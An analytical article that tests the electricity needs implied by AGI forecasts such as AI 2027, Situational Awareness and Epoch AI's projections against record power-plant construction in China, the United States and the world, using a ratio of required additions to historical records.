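# The electricity assumed in AGI forecasts, compared with the fastest power build-outs on record

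## What the forecasts say about electricity, and how a building record can test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all the mental work people do. Some people who forecast its arrival have also estimated how many computer chips it would take. Chips run on electricity, so a date for AGI tends to imply a date by which a certain number of power plants must be built. That part of a forecast is unusually easy to check, because statisticians have counted power plants for decades and comparing construction between years doesn't require an opinion about machine intelligence.

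Forecasts differ widely in how much power they expect AI to need. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the need of all the AI in the world at 62 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*) projects about 100 GW around 2030 for a single training cluster, meaning the chips that work together to train one model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects the largest training run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, between a twenty-fifth and a sixth of Aschenbrenner's figure for much the same thing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* continues past 2027 to a robot economy that doubles in size in about a year or less. It gives no figure in gigawatts for that economy, but an economy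 that doubles must also double its power supply unless it produces more with each unit of electricity.

### Who made these forecasts, and how seriously they meant them

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario about a fictional company named OpenBrain, told mostly month by month. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They called it their "best guess" and also one of many possible futures.

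The year in the title was their mode, the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of having arrived, were later, as happens when a forecaster thinks AGI could come soon but might also take decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, these medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively.

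A later date for AGI probably doesn't push the 62 GW back by the same number of years. Dean derived the figure from the production of AI chips, in a part of the supplement that he labeled "uncertain but informed" and described as relatively independent of the story. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 could still accept it. The robot economy depends more on the story, because it starts in 2028 under the direction of a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project also wrote that its forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than anything after it.

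*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays published in June 2024 by Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI. He extrapolated the growth of the largest training clusters from 2022 to 2030 in one table and the growth of worldwide AI investment in another, and described both as rough calculations. In the investment table, AI's power needs reach 100 percent of US electricity production around 2030. He considered it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would be enough for AGI, and the cluster table lists about 10 GW for that cost. The table also includes a 100 GW cluster, which he thought would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out to be harder than he expected.

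Epoch AI's range comes from *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper it wrote in August 2025 with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry. This is the most conventional document of the group. The researchers measured how fast the power demand of the biggest training runs had grown (about 2.2 times a year), considered which of the underlying trends could last, and extended those to 2030. They made no prediction about AGI. Epoch AI also considered more than 100 GW for all AI worldwide plausible by 2030, including more than 50 GW in the United States. It did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and said it was not certain that growth on this scale was feasible. A comparison with past construction helps answer that question.

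### Power, energy and what a power plant's size means

Power is the rate at which energy is delivered, so a plant that produces 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year delivers 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. Situational Awareness puts US electricity generation at about 4,250 TWh a year. Divided by 8,760 hours, that is an average power of about 485 GW.

American power plants had a combined nameplate capacity, the most they can produce at any moment, of about 1,280 GW in early 2025, according to Dean. Their average output is much lower, at 485 GW, because plants stand idle when demand is low, fuel is expensive, or the sun is down. A plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its nameplate capacity, and these numbers imply about 38 percent for the US fleet as a whole. For a solar farm it might be 20 percent, so 1 GW of panels yields 0.2 GW on average. A steady load of 1 GW would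 then need the yearly output of 5 GW of panels, plus some way to supply power at night.

The same demand can look large or small depending on what it is divided by. Dean put American AI at 50 GW by the end of 2027 and called this around 3.5 percent of US power capacity. Aschenbrenner described his 100 GW cluster as more than 20 percent of US electricity production. The cluster is twice as large as Dean's figure, but its percentage is about six times as large because Dean divided by nameplate capacity and Aschenbrenner by energy actually generated. Measured Aschenbrenner's way, Dean's 50 GW comes to about 10 percent, if the chips run at full power all year.

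Most power figures for AI refer to the maximum a data center can draw. EPRI defines power demand as the peak of the whole facility, including cooling, and notes that a data center with a peak of 100 megawatts (0.1 GW) will probably not use that much around the clock.

Power figures for AI can refer to IT power, which is what the computing hardware can draw, or to facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead and is what a utility has to plan for. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,400 watts with its share of networking, storage and cooling, according to an estimate Aschenbrenner took from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses a higher ratio, multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to get facility power. On that basis, all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Dean's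 figure of 62 GW, for two years later, is about twice that. Epoch AI's figures for single sites, however, are in IT power, so the load on the grid is higher than the figures in its tables.

Because chips keep changing, forecasters count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing performance. A chip six times as fast as an H100 counts as six. The unit measures computation, not electricity, so forecasters also have to assume how many watts each H100-equivalent needs. Dean and Aschenbrenner both arrived at 100 million H100-equivalents, but Dean was counting all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027, and Aschenbrenner was counting one cluster around 2030. Aschenbrenner allowed 1,000 watts for each and got 100 GW. Dean expected newer chips to need only 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, and with older, less efficient chips still in service, his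 total came to 62 GW.

### One site, one country, the world

That last difference, in what a figure covers, causes more trouble than any of the units. These are some of the quantities that people mix up:

| What the figure covers | Case | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One site | Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in mid-2026 (Epoch AI) | 0.95 GW of IT power |
| One training run, at one or more sites | The largest in 2030 (Epoch AI) | 4–16 GW |
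| One company | The leading AI company, end of 2027 (Dean) | about 10 GW |
| All AI in one country | United States, end of 2027 (Dean) | 50 GW |
| All AI in the world | End of 2027 (Dean) | 62 GW |
| A whole economy | All US electricity, yearly average | about 485 GW |

Dave Friedman, who writes a Substack newsletter, assumed that the 100 million H100-equivalents in *AI 2027* all belonged to OpenBrain, and objected that one company would be drawing 70 GW. A reader pointed out that the supplement gives OpenBrain only 18 percent of the world's computing power. Dean's estimate for the company is about 10 GW, so Friedman was objecting to a figure seven times larger than the one in the scenario.

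News coverage of the EPRI paper contained a similar mistake. *AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants* (Behr, 2025) correctly gave 50 GW as AI's possible peak requirement in 2030. The summary line above the article gave it as the peak electricity need of the entire United States, which already uses nearly ten times as much on average.

A training run can be split across sites, so comparing its power demand with the capacity of a single plant can be misleading. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, observed that the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of around 7 GW, while training a leading model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade. Developers have already synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports include an illustration of a 10 GW run spread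 over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometers. Even Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster, which would use nearly as much power as all of US industry averaged in 2025 (120 GW, by Ostrovsky's figure), would not have to be in one place.

False reassurance usually comes from judging a local load by a global total. Data centers of all kinds use a modest share of the world's electricity, about 1.5 percent according to *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026). But in Memphis, a single xAI training cluster accounted for 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand, and at about 0.15 GW it was small by later standards.

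### The record ratio

With the units and the scope settled, testing a forecast against the building record takes three steps.

1. Turn the forecast into gigawatts added per year.
2. Find the largest comparable addition on record.
3. Divide the required addition by the record. The result is the record ratio.

A ratio of 0.5 means that builders have already managed twice the required pace. At a ratio of 4, they would have to build four times as much in a year as anyone ever has. A ratio that high is a reason to examine the forecast more closely, although builders do break records.

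The division is trivial, and nearly all the mistakes happen before it. Forecasts mostly give a level, such as 62 GW, and the test needs the change from one year to the next. Dean's table has 29 GW at the end of 2026 and 62 GW at the end of 2027, an addition of 33 GW in one year. (The scenario's own page shows 38 GW for 2026, which would leave only 24 GW to add. The authors did not reconcile the two.)

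When a forecast gives only a starting level and a final one, spreading the increase evenly over the years makes the forecast look too easy to meet. EPRI's figures for the United States are 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. That averages about 9 GW a year, but growth at a constant percentage rate would add about 18 GW in the final year alone. In the extreme case of a quantity that doubles every year, each year's addition equals the total at the start of that year, so the record ratio also doubles every year.

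For the second step, "comparable" has to mean the same scope and the same measure. A forecast for American AI should be compared with the most the United States has built in a year, to see whether it has done this before, and with the most any country has built in a year, to see whether anyone has. A forecast for all AI should be compared with the most the whole world has built in a year. These records all count power plants built for every customer, and AI would have to share new plants with other uses, such as air conditioners and electric cars.

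The choice between nameplate capacity and average output matters just as much, because data centers need power day and night and much of the world's new capacity is solar. Suppose a country added 100 GW of solar panels in its best year, with a capacity factor of 20 percent. Measured against nameplate capacity, a new round-the-clock load of 33 GW has a record ratio of 0.33, well within precedent. But those panels deliver 20 GW on average, and measured against that the ratio is 1.65, which exceeds the country's record.

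## The fastest additions of generating capacity on record

In 2025, China added more generating capacity than any country had before in a single year. It installed more than 300 GW of solar panels and also built wind farms, coal plants, dams and reactors. Worldwide additions also set a record that year, mainly because of China. The American record is from 2002.

### China in 2025

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to the official count by its National Energy Administration (NEA). AFP's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) puts that at around twice the capacity of all of Germany's power plants combined. Solar made up 315 GW, wind 119 GW, and coal and gas about 93 GW. Most of the remaining 16 GW was hydropower. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, calculated that the wind and solar additions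 amounted to about 17,000 turbines, or two an hour, and about 500 million panels.

China had 3,890 GW of capacity at the end of the year, 16.1 percent more than at the start, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). These figures imply a net addition (the capacity of new plants minus that of closed plants) of about 540 GW, so China closed very little and its gross and net additions are nearly the same.

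The China Electricity Council, an industry body, counted 550 GW of additions in the same year, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026) (the title mistranslates the council's name). That differs from the count above by 1 percent, which is too little to matter for any comparison with AI. The gap for solar is larger. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives nearly 370 GW of new Chinese panels, against the NEA's 315 GW. Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into the alternating current (AC) that the grid uses. Developers usually install more panels than the inverter can handle at noon, so a solar farm's capacity is higher when measured by its panels than by its inverters. The NEA measures AC capacity, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and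 this difference in measurement probably explains most of the gap.

Almost no one expected China to add as much solar as it did in 2025. In February of that year, the country's solar trade association forecast 215 to 255 GW of new capacity. It raised the range to 270 to 300 GW in July, and the total was still higher. Part of the surge came from developers hurrying to finish projects before June, when China replaced long-term fixed prices for solar power with competitive auctions. They hurried again at the end of the year, installing more than 40 GW in December alone.

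The pace has since dropped. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), citing the NEA's monthly release, reported that China had 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026. That is about 270 GW more than at the start of the year, compared with an increase of about 400 GW in the same ten months of 2025. The record will almost certainly stand for at least another year. To match the 2025 total, China would have to add more than 270 GW in November and December, and it added about 140 GW in those two months of 2025. The China Electricity Council expects about 400 GW for the whole of 2026.

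### The United States in 2002, 2025 and 2026

American developers added 58 GW of generating capacity in 2002, during a boom in gas-fired power, and 57 GW of it burned natural gas, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025). The addition was roughly 7 percent of the country's capacity at the time, which was about 850 GW. China's record addition, measured in gigawatts, is more than nine times as large.

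The United States added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, close to its record and the most since 2002, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But 15 GW of that was batteries. Batteries help a grid meet evening demand, but they only store electricity, losing a little in the process. Without them, the United States added 38 GW, about two thirds of the 2002 figure. Chinese statisticians leave batteries out of the capacity total and list them separately, so the 62 GW of storage China added in 2025 is not part of its total.

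These are all gross figures. Mining Connection's *EIA* (2026), which carried the agency's text, reports that plant owners had planned to retire 12.3 GW in 2025 but closed only 4.6 GW, the least since 2008, partly because the Department of Energy issued emergency orders to keep plants open. Subtracting those closures and the batteries leaves a net gain of about 33 GW. Adding up the changes by technology, including a few small ones not listed here, gives a similar total of about 35 GW. Large solar farms grew by 27.7 GW, according to Electrek (2026), and North American Clean Energy's *Renewables were 26% of U.S. electrical generation* (2026) lists gains of 6.2 GW for wind and 5.7 GW for gas and a loss of 4.4 GW for coal. Homes and businesses added another 6.3 GW of small solar systems, which the 53 GW does not include.

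Developers told the EIA that they planned to add much more in 2026. The planned 86 GW included about 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 12 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas. These additions would easily break the 2002 record, but without the batteries, they would exceed it by only 4 GW.

Developers tend to build less than they plan. In August 2025 they still expected to add 64 GW that year, but they finished 53 GW. Gearino (2026), in *So Much Solar*, reviewed the plants that opened in the first half of 2026 and found solar far ahead, followed by batteries. A summary of that article, Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026), gives 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil-fuel plants. These total about 22 GW before wind and smaller sources, compared with about 23 GW from all sources in the first half of 2025. Developers finish many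 projects in the last months of a year, so 2026 could still pass 58 GW. It would be a mistake to treat 86 GW as a record before developers have built it.

### The world

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) counted 692 GW of new renewable capacity worldwide in 2025, net of closures. According to GDN Online's *Near 700 GW surge in 2025 proves renewable energy resilience* (2026), this was 85.6 percent of the growth in total capacity. These figures imply that total capacity grew by about 808 GW (692 / 0.856), including about 116 GW from coal, gas, nuclear and other non-renewable plants.

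IRENA revised its numbers slightly in July 2026, and UNFCCC's *Renewable power generation records its fastest growth ever* (2026) puts renewable capacity at 5,200 GW at the end of 2025, or 49.5 percent of the global total. Total world capacity was therefore about 10,500 GW, and the year's growth was a little over 8 percent.

The IEA also gives a figure of 800 GW for 2025, which is close to the world total but covers only renewables. The IEA counts over 600 GW of new solar where IRENA (2026) counts 511 GW, and China accounts for about 55 GW of that difference. IRENA's lower count fits better with the NEA's figures. On that basis, China accounted for two thirds of the world's net growth in capacity. The European Union added nearly 85 GW of renewables by the IEA's count, a record for the EU.

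### From nameplate capacity to average power

Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22 percent of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A benchmark for AI therefore has to use average power rather than generating capacity.

Chinese statistics include full-load hours for each kind of plant, meaning the number of hours a plant would have to run at maximum output to produce what it actually produced in the year. China Lianhe Credit Rating's *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), an analysis of the power industry, gives the China Electricity Council's figures for 2025. Solar plants averaged 1,088 hours, which is a capacity factor of 1,088 / 8,760, or 12.4 percent. This is well below the 20 percent one might assume for a solar farm in a sunny place. At 12.4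 percent, 315 GW of new panels can be expected to deliver 315 × 0.124 = 39 GW on average.

The same calculation applies to the other technologies. For hydropower and nuclear, new capacity is the increase in the statistics bureau's year-end totals. The last column shows the actual change in each source's output between 2024 and 2025, calculated from the bureau's generation figures.

| Source | New capacity in 2025 (GW) | Full-load hours | Capacity factor | Expected average output (GW) | Actual change in average output (GW) |
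| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 315 | 1,088 | 12.4% | 39 | +38 |
| Wind | 119 | 1,979 | 22.6% | 27 | +15 |
| Coal and gas | 93 | 4,147 | 47.3% | 44 | −5 |
| Hydropower | 13 | 3,367 | 38.4% | 5 | +4 |
| Nuclear | 1.6 | 7,809 | 89.1% | 1.5 | +4 |
| Total | 543 | | 21% | 116 | +56 |

The plants added in the largest building year on record should produce about 116 GW on average, a little over a fifth of their nameplate capacity. Coal and gas should provide the largest share of that output, though they made up only a sixth of the capacity China built. An average of 116 GW comes to about 1,020 TWh over a year, close to a quarter of the electricity the United States generates annually.

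The result depends somewhat on the year, because full-load hours fell in 2025 for solar, wind and thermal (fuel-burning) plants. With 2024 hours, the same new plants would come to 125 GW. The calculation also assumes that new plants perform like old ones. New wind turbines probably perform better, and new coal plants could perform better or worse depending on how often grid operators use them.

The China Electricity Council expects China to add more than 400 GW of capacity in 2026 but only about 100 GW of "effective" generating capability, roughly equal to the expected growth in peak demand, according to a news report on the council's forecast (Liao 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). Effective capability is the power reliably available when demand is highest, which differs from average power, but the discount is similar, to about a quarter of the nameplate figure.

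One can estimate worldwide capacity factors from output. Solar plants generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, or 317 GW on average, according to the think tank Ember's annual review, as reported in Argus' *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). IRENA's figures imply that the world had about 2,135 GW of solar in the middle of the year, which gives a capacity factor of 15 percent. The same method gives about 25 percent for wind. At those rates, the 511 GW of new solar produces 76 GW on average and the 159 GW of new wind produces 40 GW. If the 116 GW of new non-renewable plants run as much as Chinese coal plants do, they add 55 GW, and hydropower and biomass add about 9 GW. The total is about 180 GW. The non-renewable share is the weakest part of this estimate because it combines plants with very different capacity factors.

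The US record is the 58 GW added in 2002. The data don't support an elaborate estimate of that capacity's average output, so the simplest choice is to apply the 38 percent capacity factor that the whole US fleet averages today, which gives 22 GW.

If American solar runs at 25 percent of capacity, wind at 35 percent and new gas plants at 60 percent, the 27 GW of solar, 6 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas added in 2025 would deliver about 12 GW on average. That is little more than half the average power of the 2002 additions, although the nameplate capacity added in 2025, including batteries, nearly equaled that of 2002.

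### Why China's generation rose by only half as much

China's power plants generated 10,575 TWh in 2025, and the China Electricity Council put the increase over 2024 at 488 TWh. The increase is equivalent to an average of 56 GW, compared with the 116 GW that the new plants should be able to produce.

Coal and gas account for 49 GW of the 60 GW gap. China opened 93 GW of these plants but burned slightly less fuel, because wind and solar covered 95 percent of the growth in electricity use. Thermal plants ran 232 fewer hours than the year before. Grid operators needed the new coal plants mostly as a reserve for hot afternoons and windless evenings. Myllyvirta warned that building so many would sharply reduce the utilization of coal and gas plants and could hinder clean energy.

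Wind accounts for another 12 GW. China started the year with about 520 GW of turbines, and the average turbine lost 148 full-load hours. That alone cut output by about 77 TWh, or an average of 9 GW. China Lianhe Credit Rating attributes the drop to weaker winds and to curtailment, where grid operators order a plant to cut its output because the lines or customers can't take the power. Wind construction also sped up in the second half of 2025, and a turbine that starts in November adds only a few weeks of output to that year's total.

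For solar, the expected and actual figures match almost exactly, partly by luck. Existing panels lost 113 full-load hours to weaker sunshine and curtailment, a loss of around 11 GW, and the 40 GW of panels that developers finished in December generated almost nothing before the year ended. But panels installed late in 2024 ran for their first full year in 2025, which offset most of the shortfall. Nuclear output rose by more than the new reactors added because existing reactors ran longer.

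A grid generates only as much as its customers use, so the 56 GW measures growth in Chinese demand at least as much as what builders can do. If a large new load had appeared in 2025, operators could have run the coal plants more. Chinese coal and gas units were available to run about 92 percent of the time, according to the council. At that rate, the 93 GW of new units could deliver 86 GW instead of 44 GW, and everything China built in 2025 could supply about 158 GW. Older plants could also generate more, since China's whole thermal fleet has a capacity of 1,539 GW and averaged 722 GW. Much of the unused capacity has to be kept ready for peaks in demand, and running it would take a lot more coal, but China can supply some new data centers before it builds more plants.

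### The largest one-year rises in electricity generated

The largest annual increase in China's electricity generation came in 2021, when factories were running hard after the first year of the pandemic. Generation rose by about 755 TWh, or 9.7 percent, which is 86 GW averaged over the year. Electricity use grew by an average of 6.6 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, according to the council, which works out to about 570 TWh a year. The increase in 2025 was below that average.

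These figures are easy to confuse with a narrower Chinese series that covers only the larger power producers. In that series, generation grew 2.2 percent to 9,716 TWh in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026), compared with growth of 4.8 percent in the full total. China Lianhe Credit Rating reports growth of 12.2 percent, apparently because it divided the full total for 2025 by the narrower one for 2024. The monthly figures for 2026 also come from the narrower series, and were up only 1.8 percent through October.

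Annual US electricity generation has never risen by much more than the 175 TWh it gained in 2010, an increase of 4.4 percent, or 20 GW on average. Generation was recovering from the recession and remained below its 2007 level, so most of the added power came from existing plants. The EIA expects electricity use to rise by 53 TWh in 2026 and by 131 TWh in 2027, mostly because of data centers, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* (2026). The 2027 increase would average 15 GW, three quarters of the 2010 record, and would not follow a recession.

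The world's largest increase, in 2021, was also a recovery. Global demand grew by about 1,400 TWh that year, or 5.4 percent, which is an average of 160 GW. For 2025, Ember counted growth of 849 TWh, or 97 GW, while the Energy Institute counted about 940 TWh, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* (2026). Because two respected counts for the same year differ by 10 percent, the difference between a record ratio of 0.95 and one of 1.05 means little. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* shows slower growth in 2025 (3 percent) than in 2024 (4.4 percent).

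Solar generation rose by about 640 TWh (73 GW) in 2025, meeting three quarters of the growth, according to Ember. Wind's largest annual increase was 265 TWh (30 GW) in 2021, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*. In 2025, wind generation rose by 205 TWh and nuclear by 35 TWh (4 GW).

### Gas, coal and nuclear

Plants that run on fuel are the closest match for a data center because they can produce power at any hour, but their record build-outs have been much smaller than solar's.

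The United States added 57 GW of gas capacity in 2002, which is still the most any country has added in a year. At the average US capacity factor, those plants would supply an average of 22 GW, but gas plants can run far more than that when there is demand. At the 92 percent availability of Chinese gas units, they could have supplied 52 GW.

China holds the record for adding coal capacity. It opened 93 GW of thermal plants in 2025, 75 percent more than in 2024, and most of that, probably close to 80 GW, was coal. Those coal plants would generate about 38 GW on average if they ran for as many hours as Chinese thermal plants did in 2025, and up to 74 GW if they ran whenever they were available. China had also opened roughly 90 GW of thermal plants in 2006, at the height of an earlier coal boom. Its economy was much smaller then, so the 2025 figure is unlikely to be a physical limit.

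The world added nuclear power fastest in 1984 and 1985, when it connected about 31 GW of reactors to the grid each year. If they ran for as many full-load hours as Chinese reactors do today, 31 GW of reactors would deliver about 28 GW on average, more than the wind turbines China built in 2025 would deliver. But those reactors were spread across many countries, and most had been under construction since the 1970s. China's nuclear capacity grew by less than 2 GW in 2025.

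### The records on three measures

The percentages in this table show each addition as a share of the system just before it, measured in capacity for new plants and in TWh for extra electricity. They are for the years with the largest absolute additions. Smaller grids have grown faster in percentage terms, including the US grid in the mid-20th century. The average power figures for new plants assume typical running hours, so plants that burn fuel could deliver more by running longer.

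| Record | Year | Nameplate (GW) | Average power (GW) | Share of existing system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **New capacity, all sources** | | | | |
| China | 2025 | 543 | 116 | 16% |
| United States | 2002 | 58 | 22 | 7% |
| World (net of closures) | 2025 | 808 | 180 | 8% |
| **New capacity, one source** | | | | |
| Gas, United States | 2002 | 57 | 22 | 7% |
| Coal, China | 2025 | about 80 | 38 | 2% |
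| Nuclear, world | 1984 and 1985 | about 31 | 28 | about 1% |
| **Extra electricity in one year** | | | | |
| China (755 TWh) | 2021 | – | 86 | 9.7% |
| United States (175 TWh) | 2010 | – | 20 | 4.4% |
| World (about 1,400 TWh) | 2021 | – | 160 | 5.4% |

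## The 62 gigawatts assumed in AI 2027

Dean arrived at 62 GW by estimating how many AI chips the world's factories could make by the end of 2027, how fast those chips would be and how much electricity they would need. He did not estimate how many power plants could be built. He assumed only that US generating capacity would grow from 1,280 GW in early 2025 to 1,350 GW, which now looks cautious because the United States gained about 48 GW in 2025 alone, or 33 GW without batteries.

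### From chip factories to 100 million H100-equivalents

The forecast multiplies the total area of AI chips that factories make in a year by the performance per unit of area, measuring both relative to Nvidia's H100. For 2027, Dean expected 25 million H100-sized chips with 2.4 times the H100's performance, or 60 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Adding the 40 million already available gives 100 million H100e.

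| Year | H100-sized chips made | Performance per area (H100 = 1) | New H100e | H100e available at year's end | Watts per new H100e | AI power worldwide (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3 million | 0.66 | 2 million | 4 million | 1,300 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million | 750 | 15 |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million | 700 | 29 |
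| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million | 550 | 62 |

To estimate how fast production could grow, Dean looked for the slowest part of the supply chain. He ruled out silicon wafers, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3 percent of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. The tighter limits were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. He expected capacity for both to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to manufacture, which gave growth of about 1.65 times a year. After 2027, he expected wafers to become the limit and slow growth to about 1.25 times a year.

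Performance per unit of chip area had been growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, and Dean checked that trend against Nvidia's plans. He expected the company's Rubin chip, the standard model of 2027 in his forecast, to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times the area. That is 2.5 times the performance per unit of area in three years, which matches the trend.

The scenario's assumption that AI speeds up research barely affects this calculation. Dean raised the 2027 performance figure from 2.2 to 2.4 to account for AI-assisted chip design. Without that increase, factories would make 55 million H100e in 2027 instead of 60 million, and AI would need about 59 GW at the end of the year.

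### From chips to gigawatts

Dean based his power figures on Nvidia's main products. He put the H100's peak power at 1,000 watts, including its share of the data center's other power use. Its successor, the B200, needs 1,700 watts but is 2.5 times as fast, so it uses 680 watts per H100e. For Rubin, he assumed a further efficiency gain of about 25 percent, which gave roughly 3,300 watts for a chip as fast as six H100s, or 550 watts per H100e.

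The last step of the forecast is short:

- 60 million new H100e × 550 watts = 33 GW
- 29 GW at the end of 2026 + 33 GW = 62 GW

The same sum for 2026 gives 32.5 GW, but the table lists 29 GW. Dean assumed that chips stay usable for about four years, so the difference is probably old chips that he retired. He doesn't seem to have retired any in 2027, but removing the chips made in 2023 would lower the total by less than 3 GW.

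AI 2027 places about 50 GW of the 62 GW in the United States. That share is smaller than the 87 percent of the world's AI computing power that American companies own in its forecast for 2027, which leaves room for a few of their data centers to be abroad. The 50 GW is 3.7 percent of the US power capacity it assumes. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, would use about 18 million H100 equivalents, which need 10 GW at 550 watts each.

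The scenario also has China pool most of its AI chips in one development zone. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Footnotes* to the scenario give this site 2 million H100e and 2 GW in early 2027, then 5 million H100e and 4 GW later that year. China could easily supply that much electricity. The plants it built in 2025 should produce 116 GW on average, and at that rate 4 GW takes less than two weeks to add. Chips are a much bigger obstacle. Dean expected China to have around 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, but the compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts its share at only about 5 percent. The largest AI data center in mid-2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 1 GW of IT power, half of what the Chinese zone is supposed to have a few months later.

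### The additions measured against the building records

The forecast requires 33 GW of additional power worldwide in 2027. Estimating the American addition takes one more assumption, because Dean gave a national figure only for the end of 2027. If the US share was already 80 percent at the end of 2025, American AI needed 12 GW then, and its demand has to grow by 38 GW in two years, an average of 19 GW a year. Applying 80 percent to each year's worldwide addition gives about 11 GW in 2026 and 26 GW in 2027.

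The table divides these additions by three records. The first is the most nameplate capacity built in a year, which is 808 GW for the world and 58 GW for the United States. The second is the average power those plants supply, 180 GW for the world and 22 GW for the United States. The third is the largest one-year rise in electricity generated, 160 GW for the world and 20 GW for the United States.

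| Addition in Dean's forecast | GW | Ratio to nameplate record | Ratio to average power of record plants | Ratio to record rise in generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World, 2027 | 33 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| United States, yearly average for 2026 and 2027 | 19 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| United States, 2027 alone | 26 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The forecast is well within global precedent, since AI would use about a fifth of the electricity expected from the new plants built in a record year.

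The United States has much less room. AI alone would add an average of 19 GW of new load a year for two years. Running all year, 19 GW uses 166 TWh, or 95 percent of the record annual rise, set in 2010. In 2027, AI's new load would need about 1.3 times that record. Measured by nameplate capacity, the ratio for 2027 is only 0.45, and the gas plants added in 2002 could have supplied twice AI's new load in 2027 if they had run whenever they were available.

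All these ratios assume that every chip always draws its maximum power, which overstates the electricity used. On the other hand, they also assume that no electricity goes to other customers.

### Twice the power, with fewer chips

Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, twice the 15 GW Dean had forecast. His error was in the power per chip, since the number of chips was, if anything, a little lower than he forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, compared with his 18 million. Dividing 30 GW by 15 million gives 2,000 watts per H100e, while Dean's numbers for the same date give about 830 watts.

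Epoch AI's figure is also an estimate. It depends on a multiplier of 2.5 for overhead and on sales figures that the researchers inferred from company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives uncertainty ranges that span a factor of about two for most of these sales figures.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) has since raised the estimate of chip sales through 2025 to roughly 20 million H100e. Dividing 30 GW by that number gives 1,500 watts per H100e. The chips added by the revision must also need some power, so the true figure is probably between 1,500 and 2,000 watts.

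Some of those chips had not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimated that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. At the same power per H100e, they would have needed 24 GW or 18 GW. Dean's forecast would then be too low by 40 or 20 percent instead of by half. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, gave a similar figure of about 21 GW for 2025.

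In August 2025, an earlier estimate by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute put American AI at only about 5 GW, according to Modern Power Systems. If 70 percent of the later 30 GW is in the United States, American AI would be at 21 GW, and a few months of growth can't explain a fourfold difference. The earlier estimate was probably too low, or it covered only some of the chips.

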